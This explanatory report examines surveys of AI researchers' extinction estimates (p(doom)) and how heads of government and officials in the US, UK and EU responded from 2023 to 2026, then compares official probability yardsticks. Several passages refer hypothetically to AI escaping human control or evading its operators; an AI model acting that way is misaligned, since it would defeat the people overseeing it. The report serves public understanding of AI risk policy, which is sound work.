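# How governments responded to expert estimates of a few percent chance of AI-caused human extinction

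## The estimates and how to recognise a response to them

Since 2023, many of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) have estimated the chance that it destroys humanity. Most of the figures made public are between 5 and 25 percent. An extinction estimate, informally called p(doom), is a stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. The estimates come from surveys of researchers, interviews with company heads and forecasting tournaments. They appeared while governments in Washington, London, Brussels and Beijing were writing their first rules for the most capable AI models. Heads of government, legislators and agencies had access to the estimates, and the public record shows some of what they did with them. Interpreting that record requires knowing what the estimates measured and what counts as a response.

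### The AI Impacts surveys

The most widely reported number comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the 2023 survey, it contacted about 20,000 people who had recently published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 responded. Grace, Stewart and colleagues reported the results in January 2024 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and most headlines reduced them to a 5 percent chance of extinction.

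That line is based on four questions, and every respondent got two of them. Everyone had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point, and to divide 100 percent among long-run outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of extremely bad. Later, each person got one of three randomly assigned wordings of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

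| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future AI causes it, no date | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

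The median in the loss-of-control row is 10 percent, twice the median for extinction from AI in general. These answers are inconsistent, because extinction through human inability to control AI is one way for AI to cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Different people answered the two questions, but the questions were assigned at random, and the smaller 2022 survey had produced the same two medians. Mentioning a mechanism probably made the outcome easier to picture. Whatever the cause, a change in wording alone can raise the median from 5 to 10 percent.

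These figures are also easy to misread because of their time horizons. Only 655 people saw a question with a date in it, and the date was a century away. Spread evenly over 100 years, a 5 percent risk comes to about 0.05 percent a year, or roughly 1 in 400 over five years. The even spread simplifies the arithmetic but is probably a poor assumption, since the danger depends on machines that did not exist in 2023. Still, a civil servant who plans five years ahead and a researcher who thinks about the century could hold the same belief and give very different numbers.

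The median and mean of the estimates also differ. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and the mean is their average, which a few very high answers can pull up. For example, if five people answer 0, 1, 5, 15 and 60 percent, their median is 5 percent and their mean is 16.2 percent. The 1,321 respondents to the general question produced the same median and mean. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that their answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent. A speaker can accurately quote the median to play the risk down or the mean to play it up.

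AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the response rate was 10 percent and AI Impacts analysed answers from 1,580 respondents. On the general question, the median had risen to 10 percent and the mean to 18.3 percent. With answers to the three extinction wordings pooled, 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance and 26 percent gave at least a 25 percent chance.

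That doubling of the median is less dramatic than it looks. People answer in round numbers, so the median can stay at 5 percent until about half the respondents say 10 or more, and then jump to 10. The mean rose by only two percentage points. The date of publication matters more for judging governments. From 2023 to 2025 the published median for the general question was 5 percent, so nobody can fault officials in those years for ignoring the 10 percent median, which AI Impacts had not yet released.

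In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the writer Richard Hanania looks at what is evidently the same 2024 survey, where the quartiles were 1, 10 and 25 percent, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, said that the general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" is more informative than the exact percentage, in a remark reprinted in the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024). The two readings are compatible. The answers are too scattered to establish a single figure, but they contradict the claim that nobody who works on AI takes the danger seriously.

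### Individual figures, a tournament and a statement without a number

Prominent individuals also gave figures, which are harder to interpret than the survey's. The Axios article *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, at 10 to 25 percent; Elon Musk, founder of the rival company xAI, at around 20; and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, at 10 to 20. It does not date the original statements. Amodei's figure is for a "catastrophic outcome", which could be much less severe than extinction, and Axios notes that some people use p(doom) for literal extinction while others mean the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. An official who quotes Amodei as giving a 25 percent chance of human extinction is therefore going beyond what he said.

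Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". In September 2026 he gave the BBC a more specific estimate of a 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans, potentially within a decade, and NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* quotes him as calling it not unreasonable. Giving a timeframe of a decade makes this a much stronger claim than the same probability with no time limit. Anthropic researchers issued public warnings of their own that month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Axios places Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, at the high end of the range, with 99.99 percent, and Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, at the low end. LeCun thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

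Lower figures come from people who forecast professionally or as a hobby. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) estimated the same risks and tried to change each other's minds. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* puts the tournament's estimate of extinction from AI this century near 3 percent. Sceptics usually cite the superforecasters as the more doubtful of the two groups, but IDM gives no separate figure for them. Three percent is below the AI Impacts median for roughly the same period, but the two figures are too close for a government to call one alarming and the other negligible.

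Some estimates that look higher are for much milder events than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a study in which 272 experts, by IDM's account, judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. The study counted harm as catastrophic if it reached a million deaths, 100 billion dollars in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The Covid-19 pandemic passed the first two thresholds several times over without bringing humanity close to extinction, so the study's 10 percent figure is not comparable to Hinton's.

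The best-known warning gives no probability. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, said that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, as did a few people in public office, including Ted Lieu of the US House of Representatives and Taiwan's digital minister, Audrey Tang. Signing committed them to that ranking, but not to 5 percent or any other figure. Governments have budgets, agencies and treaties for both pandemics and nuclear weapons, so their responses to AI risk can be compared with these.

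### The complaint that the survey exaggerates

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* gathered objections from several researchers who thought the AI Impacts numbers were too high or not worth collecting. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. He thought many were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective and objected that some require respondents to assume that machines outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions call for speculation about extinction with no description of how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, of the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the survey leaves out AI ethics conferences. Others distrusted AI Impacts' funding, some of which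 has come from organisations close to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most beneficial use of resources and counts AI among the main threats to humanity.

The survey's own results weaken two of these complaints. Only the question about long-run outcomes makes respondents assume high-level machine intelligence, and it produced the lowest mean of the four, 9 percent. The questions also differ in other ways, so this does not prove that the assumption did not raise the estimates, but it is hard to see it as the source of the high numbers. Van Erven complained of a missing mechanism, but the one wording that names a mechanism, loss of control, got the highest answers, so more detail would not obviously have lowered the estimates.

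Grace answered the methodological charges at length in October 2025, in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and mentioned no risks, so most recipients could not have chosen to take part because of extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 percent reached the end, so few sceptics could have taken offence and dropped out partway. The response rate of 15 percent is ordinary for a survey of this size, and a comparable 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues got 4 percent. Much of the funding goes to paying respondents about 50 dollars each, to encourage people without strong views to reply.

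The strongest evidence in the reply comes from respondents who told AI Impacts they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5 percent, the same as for all respondents. Grace grants that worried people were probably more likely to answer the survey, but this does not explain the median.

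Differences in who responded could have inflated the share of high answers. In the forum thread *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered a hypothetical case in which concerned researchers were three times as likely to respond as unconcerned ones. The true share who give a 10 percent chance or more would then be about 20 percent rather than 40. Even so, one AI researcher in five would still give a probability that no safety regulator in another industry would ignore.

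A more radical doubt comes from an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023), which Grace discusses in both her paper and her reply. The experimenters showed one group of college graduates the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". That group's estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the ordinary way. If AI researchers behave similarly, a stated 5 percent may mean very little. Grace thinks this is unlikely. She argues that someone whose real guess is one in a million, but who feels bound to give a whole number, would write 0 or 1, not 5. She also says that, to her knowledge, the effect has appeared only once. And researchers who have thought a lot about the issue, and so have presumably come across other small risks, give estimates similar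 to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers. These are decent arguments, but repeating the experiment with AI researchers would do more to settle the question than any of them.

Grace also concedes that the extinction questions cover "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so nobody knows how much of the 5 percent is for literal extinction, and some written comments suggest that the share is low. The headlines left this out. A researcher who answers 5 percent may also worry more about other problems, such as disinformation. Portfolio describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent, asked an open question, named existential risk as their main concern. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* likewise found that researchers' concerns, once sorted by subject, looked very different from the extinction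 headlines.

The estimates are therefore imprecise. The wording of the question can double them, self-selection may have inflated the upper end, and the event is not sharply defined. Of everything raised in the dispute, only the Karger experiment brings them close to zero. Whether such imprecise probabilities should influence public spending is a separate question. A government had good grounds for disputing the numbers, so doing so needs its own category of response.

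### Four responses and how to tell them apart

**Rounding to zero** means treating a small stated probability as if it were no risk at all, without giving a reason. A response counts if the record shows that the estimate had reached the official, for instance through a question in a hearing or a citation in the official's own document, and the official then left the outcome out without arguing for doing so. In a hypothetical case, a legislator asks a minister about the 5 percent in the AI Impacts survey, and the minister replies, "We are focused on the real risks, such as fraud and deepfakes." This is rounding to zero because the minister implies that extinction is not a real risk and gives no argument. The same sentence said unprompted would not be evidence of rounding to zero, because the minister might never have heard of the survey.

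A **reasoned rejection** must give a reason that bears on the estimate. The reason can be a bad one, as long as someone could check it and argue back. An invented example is "We give this survey no weight, because its median doubles when the wording changes." "Our voters care about jobs" doesn't qualify, since it explains why a politician would rather discuss something else but doesn't address the probability. Citing low forecasts as grounds for leaving AI alone qualifies but deserves suspicion. As a commenter under Hanania's essay observes, some optimistic forecasters probably expect governments to step in. An official who cites their forecasts as a reason not to act is then relying on numbers that assume government action.

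**Rhetorical uptake** occurs when an official repeats the warning in public but takes no decision that follows from it. For example, a prime minister might say, "Some of the people building this technology fear that it could end humanity, and we must take them seriously." The test is to search the same government's laws, budgets and mandates for a decision that refers to this danger, after allowing say two years, which is enough for a budget and a session of parliament. If there is no such decision, the speech was rhetorical uptake. This verdict is always provisional, and it has to take account of the official's power. A backbencher who repeats the warning and votes for a bill that fails has done about as much as a backbencher can.

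**Acting on the estimate** means making a decision on law, money or institutions that the official record ties to extinction or loss of control. An invented example is a budget line of "£30 million to test whether AI models could escape human control." The text of the decision or the official explanation accompanying it must name the danger but need not give a percentage, so the definition is broad. The budget line would show that officials thought loss of control was worth paying to study, but not that they would have decided differently if the estimate had been half a percent instead of 5 percent.

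The category does not favour any particular policy either, since a minister could fully accept the median answer and still decline to slow AI progress. Researchers disagree about what should follow from the risk. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 survey, 34 percent would have been most optimistic with faster AI progress over the next five years, 34 percent with slower progress and 29 percent with the current pace, while 72 percent wanted more safety research.

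The written record is needed because a policy's effect is poor evidence of the reason for it. Many measures that would lower the risk of extinction also serve more familiar purposes. A government might make companies test whether their models help to build biological weapons because it fears terrorists. It might restrict exports of advanced chips to hold back a rival's army, or demand better security at AI laboratories to keep out spies. Each of these could make an AI catastrophe less likely, but a government unaware of the extinction estimates could adopt all of them. Even AI researchers worry more often about misuse. In the 2024 survey, roughly 70 percent had substantial or extreme concern about dangerous groups getting powerful tools such as engineered viruses, compared with 46 percent for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

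The written record can also hide a real response. A minister who privately takes the extinction estimates seriously may defend a testing law as a matter of cyber security, because that argument wins votes and talk of extinction invites ridicule. The test for recognising a response will miss such a law because on paper it looks like ordinary security policy. The test therefore probably undercounts the governments that acted on the estimates, and private interviews with officials would be one of the few ways to find out by how much.

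## Speeches and remarks by heads of government and ministers

Public remarks are the easiest part of the record to find. Several leaders or their spokespeople talked about extinction from AI between 2023 and 2026, but most were responding to a warning rather than an estimate. The Center for AI Safety's statement contains no probability, and the reporters who asked the White House about it did not supply one. Officials who dismissed the statement therefore had no number to round down, so this section uses a slightly looser test for rounding to zero. An official meets it if somebody raised extinction and the official dropped the subject without giving a reason.

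### White House briefings in the spring of 2023

At a White House briefing at the end of March 2023, two months before the statement, Peter Doocy of Fox News quoted an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has warned about superintelligent machines for years. The expert had written that without an indefinite pause in AI development, "literally everyone on Earth will die". According to The Independent's *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*, the press secretary and several other people in the room chuckled. Jean-Pierre then said that the administration understood the concern and had had a "comprehensive blueprint in place" since October. She presumably meant its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which deals with matters such as privacy and discrimination. The expert's prediction was close to a certainty, far above the survey medians,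 so the laughter doesn't show how the room would have reacted to an estimate of 5 percent, though it does give an idea of how odd the topic sounded there.

A few days later, a reporter asked President Biden whether AI was dangerous. He answered, "It remains to be seen. Could be," according to the Associated Press (Miller, 2023).

On 30 May, the day the Center for AI Safety published its statement, a reporter whom Jean-Pierre called Peter, probably Doocy again, asked whether Biden agreed that AI posed an extinction risk on a par with nuclear war and pandemics. According to the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), she did not answer yes or no. She called AI one of the most powerful technologies of the time, said its risks had to be reduced before anyone could seize its opportunities, and reminded companies to ensure their products were safe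 before release. She also attributed the statement to Elon Musk, apparently confusing it with an open letter he had signed in March.

Jean-Pierre's main sentence predated the extinction statement she was answering. Biden had posted nearly the same words almost four weeks earlier, on 4 May, in a message that Smithsonian Magazine's *White House Urges A.I. Leaders to Consider the Technology's Risks* (2023) reproduces. Under the looser test, her answer is rounding to zero, because she was asked about extinction and talked about product safety without giving an argument for the switch. A kinder reading is that she had no instructions on a letter published that day and used the only line she had.

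At the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) on 31 May, a reporter asked John Kirby, the National Security Council's spokesman, whether the council took the extinction warning seriously. Kirby said that AI holds both promise and peril and ended with "So, yes, we're taking this extremely seriously." His response was only rhetorical, since the one action he mentioned was a recent meeting with technology executives that had taken place before the warning. Biden's executive order of that October could change this assessment, depending on what it says about extreme risks.

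Before the statement appeared, the administration had also given a reason for concentrating on existing harms. In the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023), held on 4 May, an official argued that reducing the harms of current systems would "provide the basis for effective responses" to much more powerful ones. The argument has some merit, since an agency that has learned to inspect hiring software for bias has staff, legal powers and working habits that it can later use on more dangerous systems. But experience inspecting how software behaves in ordinary use may not help much with testing for loss of control, which requires finding out what a system could do if it evaded its operators. The argument also assumes there will be enough time before the more powerful systems arrive. It concerns the order in which to address risks and does not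 address how likely extinction is, so it does not amount to a reasoned rejection.

### The European Commission

In an interview of 14 June 2023, reported in the BBC's *Using AI for loans and mortgages is big risk, warns EU boss* (2023), Margrethe Vestager, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, said that a risk of extinction may exist but that "the likelihood is quite small". She worried more about discrimination. *EU official dismisses threat of AI* (2023), from the South African site Daily Friend, quotes her at greater length, including her examples of a bank deciding on a mortgage and a municipality's social services. It also reports that she did not believe in a real threat to humanity, which goes further than the words it quotes.

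Of all the remarks from 2023, Vestager's came closest to treating the risk as zero. She called the probability small without giving a reason, then moved on. Yet plenty of people would call 5 percent "quite small", so she may not have disagreed with the median AI researcher. She compared the two dangers by how likely they were and left out the size of the harm. On that basis, discrimination by lending software will always rank above extinction, just as bicycle theft will always rank above nuclear war. She could reasonably have defended her priorities by saying that the Commission knew how to write rules for mortgage software and that nobody had shown her a rule that would prevent extinction, but she did not make that argument in the published quotation.

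Four days later her colleague Thierry Breton rejected the idea of a pause. In *Artificial intelligence*, a statement for the Commission, Breton (2023) compared AI to the car, which people first enjoyed as a source of freedom and then regulated after accidents. The comparison works for discrimination, where regulators can learn from the early cases, but works badly for extinction because nobody would be left to write the rules.

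In September the head of the Commission sounded much more worried in her State of the Union address to the European Parliament. Von der Leyen (2023) told members not to underestimate "the very real threats" from AI and read out the Center for AI Safety's sentence in full. She then proposed that Parliament adopt the AI Act soon, that the world set up an expert panel on AI like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (the United Nations body that summarises climate science), and that European start-ups be able to train their models on public supercomputers.

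She did not link any of these proposals to extinction. The warning cannot have prompted the AI Act, which the Commission had already proposed in 2021, and access to supercomputers is an industrial policy. The expert panel comes closest to a response, since it would study "the risks and its benefits for humanity". Otherwise, her use of the quotation was again mainly rhetorical, adding urgency to a law already going through Parliament.

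Vestager played down the danger of extinction and von der Leyen played it up, but they did not strictly contradict each other, because a small chance of extinction is still a real threat. Both belonged to the same Commission, which was pursuing the same AI Act when each of them spoke. It seems unlikely that either woman's view of the probability made much difference to the law.

### Sunak's argument

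Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, was the first of these leaders to argue publicly that a small probability of extinction created a duty to act. He spoke at the Royal Society in London on 26 October 2023, a week before he hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and published the government's papers on AI risk alongside the speech. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) discussed weapons, terrorism and crime, and then "the most unlikely but extreme cases", in which humanity loses control of a superintelligent AI. He then quoted the extinction statement.

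Sunak then said that people did not need to be "losing sleep over" this risk right now, and that some experts think it will never happen. But he argued that "however uncertain and unlikely these risks are", the consequences would be incredibly serious. Because so many of the biggest AI developers were giving the warning, he said, leaders had a responsibility "to take them seriously, and to act".

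No step of this argument needs a percentage, so a critic cannot defeat it by showing that the true figure is 1 percent and not 5. But the argument risks justifying too much, because if governments must act on a terrible outcome however unlikely it is, they must also act on an invasion from space. The developers' warning is what distinguishes AI from other imaginable disasters, so the case for action rests largely on whether the developers deserve to be believed.

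Sunak assumed that the signatories believed their own warning, and did not discuss why they might not. A company may gain from making its product sound immensely powerful, or from rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. But the signatories included academics with no product to sell, and companies do not usually advertise by telling customers that their product might kill everyone. Sunak's assumption was probably right, though a sceptical listener would have wanted him to defend it.

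The more serious gap is that Sunak's argument shows only that a government should do something, not how much. A small team of researchers might be enough for a one-in-a-million risk but far too little for a 5 percent risk, and listeners couldn't tell from his remarks which he had in mind. He could have given a figure, such as the 5 percent median from AI Impacts' 2022 survey, which had already been published. Instead he mentioned the experts who put the probability at zero and left out how high the others went. "Unlikely" is a fair description of 5 percent, but few people who hear a prime minister use the word would think of 1 in 20.

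Sunak could consistently tell the public not to worry while telling governments to act, because he was promising that the government would deal with the risk and give people "peace of mind that we will keep you safe". That promise depends on the government being able to stop an unsafe model, and here the speech is weak. Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models, on the grounds that companies should not be "marking their own homework". But he would not "rush to regulate", and he was relying on companies that had "trusted the UK with privileged access to their models". The institute could therefore test models only for as long as the companies allowed it.

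Sunak said he was holding back on regulation because of a general presumption in favour of innovation, and because nobody can write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". The second reason is a good argument against fixing detailed technical standards, but a much weaker one against requiring companies to admit inspectors or report alarming test results, since neither duty depends on knowing how a model works inside. He had also just told his audience that developers don't always understand what their models could become capable of, and had used this as a reason for government testing. He did not explain why limited understanding was a reason to test models but also a reason to hold back on legislation.

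Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, was more sympathetic. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, published the same day, Gill (2023) supported establishing the facts before choosing a remedy and argued that waiting kept the government agile. He also agreed that governments should take unlikely disasters seriously, as Covid had shown. But he noted that Sunak had yet to reconcile his enthusiasm for technology with his concern about extreme risks. The last part of the speech, on opportunities, supports this criticism, since Sunak promised more computing power for British AI and made no apology for being "pro-technology".

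Sunak's speech still counts as acting on the estimate, though only in the broad sense of that category, because it mentioned the danger when explaining a decision. He announced a new public body and said in the same passage that its work would range from bias and misinformation to "the most extreme risks of all". He had earlier named loss of control and extinction as the extreme case.

### Harris in London

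On 1 November 2023, the day before she joined the same summit, US vice-president Kamala Harris gave a speech at the American embassy in London, which the White House published as *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Harris (2023) began with AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons. She said that people call these threats existential because they "could endanger the very existence of humanity", and that they demanded global action. She then turned to threats that "to many people, also feel existential". If a faulty algorithm throws an old man off his healthcare plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition, and a democracy flooded with disinformation.

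Harris changed the meaning of "existential" as her speech went on. She first applied it to attacks in which people use AI as a weapon and could endanger "the lives of millions", a catastrophe but well short of extinction. She never mentioned AI escaping human control, the danger at the centre of Sunak's speech a few days before. By the end, she was using "existential" for harms that ruin one person's life, such as the loss of a health plan. This is effective rhetoric, and it makes a fair point about who is already suffering. But when the word covers both these harms and the end of humanity, it no longer helps anyone decide how much effort each deserves.

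Harris did not treat the risk of extinction as zero, since she called the present harms "additional" and said that governments must manage all the dangers. The speech alone shows only that she acknowledged the risk in words. She announced a US AI Safety Institute and a requirement for developers to submit safety test results to the government. Both could reduce extreme risks, but she presented them as protection against the "full spectrum" of harms. Whether either counts as acting on the estimate depends on the documents that set them up.

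She was also keener on legislation than Sunak. She said voluntary commitments by AI companies were only a first step, because some technology companies put profit before safety without strong oversight, and she asked Congress to pass laws swiftly. Sunak had warned about extinction in the plainest terms but wanted to wait with legislation, while she had steered the conversation towards healthcare and deepfakes, so how much a politician talks about extinction is evidently a poor guide to how much regulation he or she will support.

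### Vance in Paris

The tone had changed by 11 February 2025, when JD Vance, vice-president in the new Trump administration, spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He complained that such conferences tend to be "too self-conscious, too risk-averse" (*JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, The Spectator). The future of AI, he said, would be won by building things such as power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). Adamson and Madhani (2025) of the Associated Press took the speech as a rebuke to European attempts to curb AI's risks.

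The law firm Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists the four priorities Vance set out, none of which concerns extreme risks. They are keeping American AI the global gold standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI, and making sure its growth benefits workers.

There is too little evidence to conclude that Vance was rounding the risk to zero. He was giving a prepared speech, and nobody had asked him about extinction or presented him with an estimate. In *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, Wesley Hodges (2025), who approved of the speech, quotes him as saying that his position did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", but does not report which concerns should stay. The speech was not a reasoned rejection either. Vance complained that people are too risk-averse, which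 assumes that the probability of extinction is low, but he gave no reason to believe that it is. A summit devoted to extinction would be hand-wringing if the probability were one in a billion, but would seem rather modest if it were 5 percent.

Vance and Sunak differed less on regulation than their tone suggests. Sunak had also spoken of encouraging innovation and had declined to rush into new laws. But he had felt obliged to explain why his government would hold off despite the extinction warning, whereas Vance opened by treating safety as the subject of the previous conference.

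### Trump's answer in September 2026

In the second week of September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger supported him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10 percent. On 10 September, when Donald Trump spoke briefly to the press at Dallas Fort Worth airport, a reporter asked him whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, The Indian Express reports.

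"No, I don't have any," he replied, according to Sanger and Volz of the New York Times in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*. He was concerned that America would be in a very bad position "if we don't win AI", and added that the United States was ahead of China "by a pretty good period".

Trump's answer is the clearest example among these leaders of treating the risk of extinction as zero. The question was only about extinction, a figure of more than 10 percent had been in the news that week, and he gave no reason to think it wrong. However, there is no proof that he had seen the figure, and the reporter does not appear to have mentioned it.

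Trump said he had no concerns, but his remark about China does not support that, because competition with China does not make extinction less likely. The remark is instead a reason to press ahead, since slowing down could mean losing to China. A person could believe that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone and that a Chinese lead would be worse still. That person would be very concerned about extinction and would press ahead anyway.

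This argument for pressing ahead also assumes that an American lead makes the world safer, or at least no more dangerous. If AI escapes human control, it matters much less which country built it, and racing leaves everyone less time for precautions. The best reply is that a country with a comfortable lead has time to stop and test its models, whereas one that is behind does not. But then the "pretty good period" that Trump claimed would be a reason to give up some of the lead for safety. Xi Jinping, China's leader, was due in Washington in less than two weeks, and Sanger and Volz note that Trump talked about the state dinner rather than a possible agreement on AI.

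Sunak's remarks also recall the "1 percent doctrine" of Dick Cheney, vice-president at the time of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Cheney feared that Pakistani scientists might help Al Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, and concluded that such a terrible outcome called for action however small the chance. Sunak's argument starts from the same thought. Cheney's example shows that a probability of a few percent isn't too low for an American administration to take notice of. It doesn't settle whether acting on such small probabilities is wise, and Cheney had the advantage of an enemy to pursue and agencies trained to pursue it.

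Trump's answer does not fully describe his government's policy either. Earlier that summer he had signed an order setting up a voluntary safety review for new frontier models, though Sanger and Volz consider it full of loopholes.

### No percentages and no reasoned rejections

None of these leaders or their spokespeople gave a percentage in the remarks quoted here, though one of them may have done so on another occasion. They used the phrases "could be", "quite small" and "unlikely", each of which could describe a chance of 1 in 20, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. An AI researcher who estimates the chance at 5 percent therefore cannot tell from Vestager's or Sunak's words whether they disagree with her.

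Politicians who routinely quote figures on inflation and hospital waiting times gave none for this risk, partly because the text Sunak and von der Leyen quoted has no number in it. A number would also have been awkward. A prime minister who said "5 percent" would be asked whether he would let the public board an aircraft with those odds, and saying "unlikely" avoids that question. This may be why politicians gave no figure, but that is a guess about their motives.

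More surprisingly, none of these officials argued against the estimates. The wording effects in the AI Impacts survey and the Karger experiment were decent grounds for doubt, but no official cited either. Sunak came closest when he mentioned that experts disagreed, but he argued that governments should act anyway. The others either accepted the warning in general terms or talked about something else.

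### Belief, drafting and audience

These remarks do not reliably show what the speakers believed. Former officials told Sanger and Volz that some people in the Trump administration want to do more about AI safety but are unwilling to oppose the president. "There is a fear of getting ahead of the president," said Michael Garcia, who worked on policy at the government's cybersecurity agency until June 2026. The silence of Trump's subordinates about extinction is therefore only weak evidence that they are not worried.

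Politicians can profess more concern than they feel. Gill suspected that Sunak, with perhaps less than a year left in office, might be looking for a legacy and a distraction from trouble at home, but advised readers to take him at his word because an AI summit was unlikely to win many votes. That inference is sensible, though a prime minister seeking a legacy may not care much about votes.

Speechwriters also make it harder to tell what the speakers themselves believed. Sunak spoke in front of the Conservative slogan "Long-term decisions for a brighter future" and promised to make "the right long-term decisions", so someone concerned with the party's message evidently helped write the speech. The line about losing sleep could be his own assessment of the danger or an adviser's idea of what would look calm in the next day's papers. Jean-Pierre's reused sentence is a clearer example of prepared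 messaging. Trump's answer at the airport is probably the least scripted of the remarks and so the best guide to the speaker's own view, although he was about to receive Xi and had his own reasons to sound confident.

The speeches also had different audiences and purposes. Harris used her embassy speech to announce that ten philanthropies had pledged $200 million for causes such as protecting workers and preventing discrimination, and her examples of existential harm suited that announcement. Von der Leyen was urging a parliament to finish a law. Vance's audience included European governments whose regulations he wanted to discourage. Any of them might have described the same danger quite differently in a closed meeting of intelligence officials, who would not have needed reassurance or persuasion.

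## Official risk assessments and the words they used for small probabilities

Sunak did not commit himself to a number when he called extinction from AI "unlikely". Government analysts have less freedom, because Britain and the United States both have official scales, known as probability yardsticks, that match such words to percentage ranges. Readers can use these scales to work out what an official assessment literally claimed about AI, and sometimes to see that its writers cannot have meant it.

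### The British and American yardsticks

Defence Intelligence, part of the British Ministry of Defence, developed a common yardstick for expressing probabilities in words in the early 2000s, according to a UK government news story, and analysts across British intelligence now use an updated form. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the current version and explains that analysts use words because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55 percent would look more precise than it is. The American equivalent is in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets standards for analysis in the US intelligence agencies. The American bands below follow *ICD 203 Seven-Point Probability Scale* (2026).

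| British phrase | Range | American phrase | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% | Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10–20% | Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | about 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | about 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
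| Highly likely | about 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

The AI Impacts median of 5 percent is at the top of the "remote chance" band on the British scale. On the American scale, 5 percent is both the end of the lowest band and the start of the next, so both "remote" and "very unlikely" are correct. The 10 percent median of the 2024 survey is "highly unlikely" on the British scale, which probably sounds no more worrying to most people than "remote chance", although the estimate is twice as high. Sunak was obviously not using the British scale when he said "unlikely", because that band starts at about 25 percent, the top of Amodei's range.

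Ordinary readers do not share the official meanings of probability phrases. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski describes a quiz in which people put percentages on these phrases. Their answers varied most for "realistic possibility", which officially means 40 to 50 percent.

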